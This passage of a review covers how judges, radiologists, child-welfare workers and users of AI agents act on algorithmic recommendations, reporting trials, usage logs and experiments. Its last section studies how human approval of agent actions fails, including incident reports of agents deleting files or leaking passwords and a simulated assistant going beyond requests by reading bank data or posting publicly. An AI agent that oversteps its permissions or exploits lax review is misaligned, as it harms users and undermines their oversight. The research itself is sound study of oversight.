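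The results also don't show which radiologists benefited. A hospital can't tell whether the arrangement works as well with a newly qualified reader as with an experienced one, or whether it works as well late in the morning, when radiologists' specificity was lower in an earlier study. This matters most for mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, because no second radiologist checks them. In the study of software versions, about 13% of the cancers found at screening had scores in that range with the version used in MASAI, and 6.5% with a newer one. Updating the software could therefore change how much the programme depends on a single radiologist's accuracy, even if the routing rule stayed the same.

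## Courts and child welfare: observed decisions and field trials

If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a hearing or committed a crime if released. This is the selective labels problem. It makes a judge's error rate much harder to measure than a radiologist's, because a mammography programme eventually learns which women had cancer, including those its radiologists cleared. Child protection agencies face the same problem, because they don't know what they would have found in families they never visited.

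### Estimating errors when outcomes are missing

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss a hearing. The judge makes an error by releasing someone who misses a hearing or by detaining someone who would have attended. If all 20 detained defendants would have missed their hearings, the error rate is 12%. If all 20 would have attended, it is 32%. The records are consistent with both figures, so a designer can't use them to calculate the judge's accuracy, which is a(x) in the optimal deferral rule.

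Comparing judges can narrow the range if the court assigns cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a stricter colleague releases 60 of 100 similar defendants, and 6 of the 60 miss a hearing. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used such differences to test an algorithm. Their approach starts with the 80 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm ranks them by risk and hypothetically detains the 20 riskiest, which leaves 60 released, the same number as under the stricter judge. If only 4 of those 60 missed a hearing, the algorithm did better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The comparison can't test an algorithm that would release people whom the lenient judge detained.

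A second approach is to extrapolate from the difference between the judges. In the example, 10% of the stricter judge's released defendants missed a hearing, compared with 15% of the lenient judge's. If this trend continued in a straight line, the figure would be 20% for a judge who released everyone. The lenient judge must then have detained 8 people who would have missed a hearing and 12 who would have attended, so the error rate is 24%. This estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judge.

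*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the random assignment of judges to estimate defendants' average risk by race in New York City. It attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, not to differences in risk. Replacing the judges with an algorithm would not necessarily remove the gap. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examined an algorithm trained without data on race and found that it recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

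Even a known error rate doesn't show that a judge predicts badly, because she may have private information or may think a needless detention is much worse than a missed hearing. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, derived a test that allows for both. Suppose 40% of the people a judge releases from one age group miss a hearing, while at most 30% of those she detains from another would have done so. If she releases people whose risk is below some threshold, the first figure implies a threshold of at least 40% and the second a threshold of at most 30%. No threshold fits both, whatever private information she has, so she must be misjudging risk. The argument assumes that age affects her decisions only through risk.

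This assumption is easier to defend where the law gives judges a narrow task. New York City judges base release decisions on whether defendants would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* The test behind this estimate detects only mistakes that no threshold could explain, so the true share may be higher.

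### Judges who override a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) compared judges' overrides in bail cases with the algorithm's recommendations. The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A designer who modelled all judges by their average would stop every judge from overriding the algorithm, including the 10% who did at least as well. Modelling each judge separately could let those judges keep their discretion, but the designer would have to identify them from records in which many outcomes are missing.

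Sentencing is a harder case, because reoffending is only one of the things a judge may consider. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing. According to the 2019 version, defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. A summary of a 2021 talk by Stevenson, in the Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), reports no net fall in incarceration, even though the state had told judges that the scores were meant to reduce it. It also reports racial disparities in the scores and in how judges applied them.

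Sentences changed but reoffending did not, so a model that treats the judge as a fixed predictor would have been wrong about sentences and roughly right about reoffending. A model in which judges simply follow the score would also have been wrong, because Stevenson and Doleac found that judges systematically departed from the recommendations. These departures suggest that the judges had other objectives. For example, a judge might give a young defendant a shorter sentence because she thinks young people are less to blame, while knowing that they reoffend more often. If the designers evaluate her only on reoffending, they will count her leniency as an error.

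### A recommendation that changes the cost of a mistake

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory implies that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, and a change in Kentucky's bail system came close to testing this. Kentucky gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions*. Judges already saw these scores before June 2011. After that, they also received recommendations, but only for scores below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023).

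Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending lenient bail made judges 30–40% more likely to grant it in marginal cases. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 50%. Judges had the risk score with or without the recommendation, so better predictions can't easily explain the change. Albright attributes the change to judges being less liable for a defendant's later crime if they followed a lenient recommendation.

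Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to needlessly strict bail, and a loss of 2 to a crime after lenient bail, plus another 1 for the blame she would receive. She should grant lenient bail when the risk of a crime is below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If the recommendation removes the blame, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Her skill and information haven't changed, so a model that assumes she has a fixed error rate would predict no effect. But blame may not be the whole explanation, because judges could also have learned from the recommendation which policy the state preferred.

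The earlier version also reported that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Judges departed from these recommendations more often for Black defendants. Individual judges could have followed the advice selectively, as Ge and colleagues assumed in their theory, or judges who saw more Black defendants could have followed it less often for everyone. In the second case, no judge would be treating the two groups differently, so training judges to apply the advice consistently between groups would not close the gap. A designer would need records for each judge to tell these explanations apart.

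New York City has a similar pattern, where judges are more likely to ignore release recommendations for Black defendants, according to a Data Collaborative for Justice study described in Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*.

### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial can show how a score changes a judge's accuracy even when many outcomes are missing. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge the scores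 and recommendation only when the case number was even. The judge had a police affidavit about the arrest in every case, and sometimes also heard about the defendant's job and family.

The figures below come from the counts for 1,891 cases in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* For the first group, court staff calculated the recommendation but did not give it to the judge.

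| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Signature bonds overall | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The judge followed the recommendation slightly more often after seeing it, but granted signature bonds at almost the same rate.

Measuring whether the decisions became more accurate requires counting two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because cases were assigned to the groups at random, about the same share of people in each group would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. If more of these people received signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must have received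 cash bail.

In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, the share of defendants who received signature bonds and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the recommendation and 53.1% with it. Unnecessary cash bail must therefore have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points, although its actual rate is unknown. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, so the total error rate fell by about 1.7 points. A simple 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about six. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for case details and also found no significant improvement.

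The version published in 2025 also estimated that the recommendation alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Its analysis of new crimes favoured the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. At lower ratios, the data didn't clearly favour either. Llama 3, a language model now over two years old, was also harsher than the judge when it received the same inputs as the risk score. The best simple rule for when to show the judge the recommendation would have reduced errors by only one percentage point.

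These results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full results. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the recommendation was available and 58% when it was not. But the share of all defendants who committed a new crime did not differ significantly (28% with the recommendation available and 27% without it). Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The early analysis had found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, but little effect on racial differences.

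Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of effect. First, the score was a weak predictor, since defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Second, they estimate that the type of bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even perfect predictions could have prevented little misconduct. The 0-1 loss does not account for this second problem. It counts cash bail as correct for a person who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person commits the same crime after paying.

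### Call workers and faulty scores

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault miscalculated some of the inputs about families' histories, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores. They found that workers took the score into account but were less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

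The displayed score affected the workers' decisions, so they were not fixed predictors. They also did not follow every recommendation, since they avoided some of the software's errors. They could do this because the correct histories were still in the data system and they could hear the caller's account. The study is good evidence that side information can protect against a faulty input, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because it judged scores against the model's own corrected score, not against whether a child came to harm. Workers might be much less able to spot an error in a score they could not check.

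Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of screening decisions in the same county. They estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children. The workers' actual decisions produced a 9-point gap. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the algorithm's limitations.

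However, the smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers' judgement was good. Reversing the algorithm's choice at random in 27.5% of cases would also have reduced the gap from 20 points to 9, because random reversals move both groups' rates towards 50%. A model that assumes workers make random errors at a fixed rate could therefore predict the same reduction, even if the workers paid no attention to fairness. The interviews support the more favourable explanation, but only data on what happened to the children can show whether the overrides improved decisions.

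### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022, using reports about 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided unanimously whether to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The score depended mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the current allegation, which the teams heard in full.

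The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated them. Their harm index combines six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including those for injuries and drug exposure.

| Outcome | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
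| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points | 0.004 |

The evidence of a benefit is promising but not conclusive. Grimon and Mills specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1%. The number of new reports about the children did not change significantly. But all six kinds of visit became less frequent. The total number of hospital visits did not fall significantly, which makes it less likely that families had stopped seeking care.

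With the score, the teams still investigated about 30% of reports and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. But they chose different children, an effect that a designer who measured success by agreement with the score would have missed. Investigators found injuries in about 6% of the children they visited when the teams did not have the score, and 11% when they did. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when the score was available, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The random groups should have started with similar risks, so this suggests that the teams became better at recognising which children were safe.

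The discussion notes suggest how the score helped. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time, and the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on how the new allegation fitted into it. A fixed-error model would miss this effect, because the score changed what workers paid attention to instead of replacing their judgement.

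The score may also have reduced racial disparities. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores, but the rates were comparable when teams had the score. The sample included only 170 Black children, and as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by at least half, but these reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant joint result, but Grimon and Mills withdrew it after tracing it to a software problem.

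They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better than workers who had the score, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore better evidence that the score helped workers than that workers improved on the score. The case for keeping workers involved is stronger on disparities, because following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating Hispanic and low-income children considerably more often than the workers did.

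In a second trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supervisors in Northampton County received a risk score in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors shifted their efforts towards high scores. Foster placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened. However, later reports are a less independent measure than hospital visits, because moving a child to foster care also changes who is in a position to report a concern.

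### Why discretion helped more in some places

Side information alone can't explain why the Colorado score helped and the Dane County score did not, because decision-makers had it in both places. The judge had an affidavit and sometimes heard from lawyers, and the child protection teams heard the allegation. But the Colorado score was more informative, since hospital records showed more harm among children with higher scores. The decision in Colorado could also do more to change the outcome. An investigation can lead to services or to a child's removal from danger, whereas bail seemed to change few defendants' behaviour.

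Judges and child welfare teams also face different incentives. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation may face the blame alone, while a Colorado team has to agree on a decision and shares responsibility for it. Sharing responsibility might make it easier to depart from a score, and discussion might expose a colleague's bias. Grimon and Mills found that some disparities improved more when teams were bigger, but the county did not assign team sizes at random, so other differences between the teams could explain this.

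The court studies reached conflicting results. Angelova and colleagues found that, for most judges, overrides were worse than the algorithm's recommendations, while Imai and colleagues found that in Dane County the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The two studies covered different courts and used different algorithms and measures of error. Grimon and Mills also point out that the Dane County analysis covered only one judge, who may not have been typical.

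Differences between individuals could matter just as much in child protection, but the Colorado trial can't show which workers benefited from the score, or whether some would have made better decisions without it. About 170 workers took part, in teams whose membership changed. The county did not assign the workers at random, and the researchers had no data on their backgrounds.

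## People supervising AI agents: usage data, surveys and experiments

An AI agent completes a task in many small steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. The software around it lets some steps go ahead and asks the user to approve others through a permission prompt, which briefly describes the step and has buttons to allow or refuse it. The rules for when to ask serve as the rejector, and the user is the decision-maker.

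A radiologist's job is to read scans, but a person using an AI agent wants a working program or a booked trip, and every approval prompt delays it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that such users must oversee the agent while pursuing their own goal, although the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than they can review them. Approval prompts can become so routine that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

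### Approvals and interruptions in usage logs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed its settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

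Anthropic attributes both trends to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each step in advance. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, so the trends could appear without users becoming less careful. But many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

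The logs don't prove that experience changes people's behaviour. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged at least five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which need more interruptions. The logs also omit checks made elsewhere, such as a colleague reading the finished code.

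Anthropic also examined other companies' products that use its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified them as involving a person.

### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But if one prompt in 100 described a harmful step, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review prompts. Users did reject 39% of the plans the agent presented, which shows that they are willing to refuse, though rejecting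 a plan may just be a way to ask for changes.

To measure directly how carefully people review an agent's requests, researchers have to plant harmful ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

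The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with automated checks. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who answered more than 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether one tester in seven is always careful or every tester is careful one time in seven. A model of individual reviewers could help a company a lot in the first case, by identifying the careful ones, but would be useless in the second.

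### Incident reports and code reviews

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files, for example by overwriting source code, deleting personal documents or leaking passwords. They concluded that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command's effects. Six involved both.

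A single accuracy figure for the user would not separate these two problems. When an agent runs without asking, nobody judges the individual steps, so the user's skill at judging them makes no difference. When a prompt is uninformative, the user does decide, but a more careful user might do no better. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line, so the second problem is probably widespread.

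The 105 reports are 36% of the total, but this is not the rate at which user review fails, because people report lost files much more often than prompts that worked or sessions in which nothing went wrong. The total also includes 83 reports of weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) uses code review records to track how 400 people's decisions changed as they repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share for which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval rates rose for about 52% of the reviewers and fell for 28%. Half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so chance alone would change most people's rates, but it would raise and lower them about equally often. The average shift therefore looks real. Reviewers may have become careless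 or learned which agents to trust, or the agents may have improved, and approval rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Trust, habit and deadlines

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 70.1% said in answer to another question that they paid close attention to permissions, so these self-reports are only a rough guide to behaviour.

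About 77% of respondents also said they checked more carefully when an agent's request involved writing or deleting something or gaining extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If these reports are accurate, people are more reliable on the prompts that matter most, and their overall approval rate makes them look more careless than they are.

One interviewee had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Some proposed systems use past approvals to learn when to stop asking. Such a system could interpret repeated hurried approvals as a settled preference, and would then give the user fewer chances to correct it.

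The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through industry contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

Prompts are only one part of supervision. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, monitor it live and review the results afterwards. To save effort, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

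### Confident reviewers and hidden defects

The laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows that that shortcut can fail badly. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, the task was dull or they felt confident in the AI. Checking less can be sensible, but some users realised only later that they had checked too little.

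The researchers then gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each, and an agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the automatic tests, and in two it passed them but contained a defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have identified the bad approvals. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

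The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were very small, but the results suggest that companies would do better to choose reviewers who understand the task than reviewers who use agents often.

Seeing the agent fail may also make people check its next piece of work more carefully. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after one with a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the pattern fits the interviews, in which people said that an obvious error had made them start checking again. A rejector that tracks the person's recent answers, like that of Mou and colleagues,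 might therefore also need to track whether the agent has recently made an obvious mistake.

### Rules that users write in advance

Letting users decide once about a whole category of actions might reduce approval fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven overreached by going beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about the trip.

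One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the user. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
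|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when shown | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later put all new recruits in the group with rules. The difference was 25.0 points among the 94 people recruited before that change, so the later recruits don't explain it. The difference between the user's own rules and the model's review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

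The rules gave little protection because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Most decisions therefore came back to them during the day, and they usually approved the actions. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

In the last row of the table, the approval rate for people who wrote rules is 26 percentage points higher than the first group's, but this analysis was exploratory and the rates aren't directly comparable. People who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts in it, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. Their absence raises the approval rate even if nobody's judgement changes. Counting the 31 actions that the rules blocked as refusals and the 15 that they allowed as approvals gives an approval rate of 60.4% (148 of 245). On that assumption, the missing prompts account for about 6 of the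 26 points. The other 20 repeat the main result, and the experiment can't explain them. Participants may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

The 46.1% in the second group covers the same seven actions and every participant, so it doesn't have this problem. But 70% of the prompts those people saw were for overreaching actions, compared with 39% in the first group. They also knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. The gap of about six points between the groups could be due to either difference, or to chance.

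Approving an overreaching action was not always a mistake. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might welcome, while only 21% approved the public post. But participants in the group with rules also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said, before the simulation, the assistant should never take.

### A check without a fixed reliability

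In the experiments with agents, people's reliability depended on how the supervision worked. Yan's participants judged the same seven actions differently under different rules for when to ask, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. These results don't fit a model that assigns people a fixed accuracy for each kind of case, or the purchasing model, which assumes the manager is always correct.

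A designer who assumes that users catch harmful requests at a fixed rate can make the wrong choice. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session, and harmful ones are equally likely at any point. The user catches 17% of the harmful requests in the first 50 prompts and 5% of those in later prompts. If the agent asks for approval of every request, the user catches 11% of the harmful ones. If a filter sends the user only the 50 riskiest requests, and these include 90% of the harmful ones, the user catches 17% of that 90%, or about 15% of all harmful requests, with half as many prompts. A designer who assumed a constant 11% would expect the filter to reduce the share caught to about 10%, and might reject it.

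The content of approval prompts could matter as much as their number. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers who saw a summary of an action's consequences decided faster than those who saw the same evidence as a plain log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the study was too small to be sure of that difference.

Supervisors' reliability may also change over months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents weakens the skills that supervision requires, because people get less practice at the work. Their evidence comes mostly from other kinds of automation and AI. To test the claim for agents, researchers would need to measure how many planted errors the same people catch as they gain experience. The code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* came back repeatedly, but the study had no planted errors for them to find.

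A company could run such a test by adding harmless dummy prompts to ordinary work. If a person catches about 14% of them, the company would need about 185 dummy prompts to estimate that person's catch rate to within five percentage points. Someone who met dummy prompts that often would probably start looking for them and be more careful than usual.
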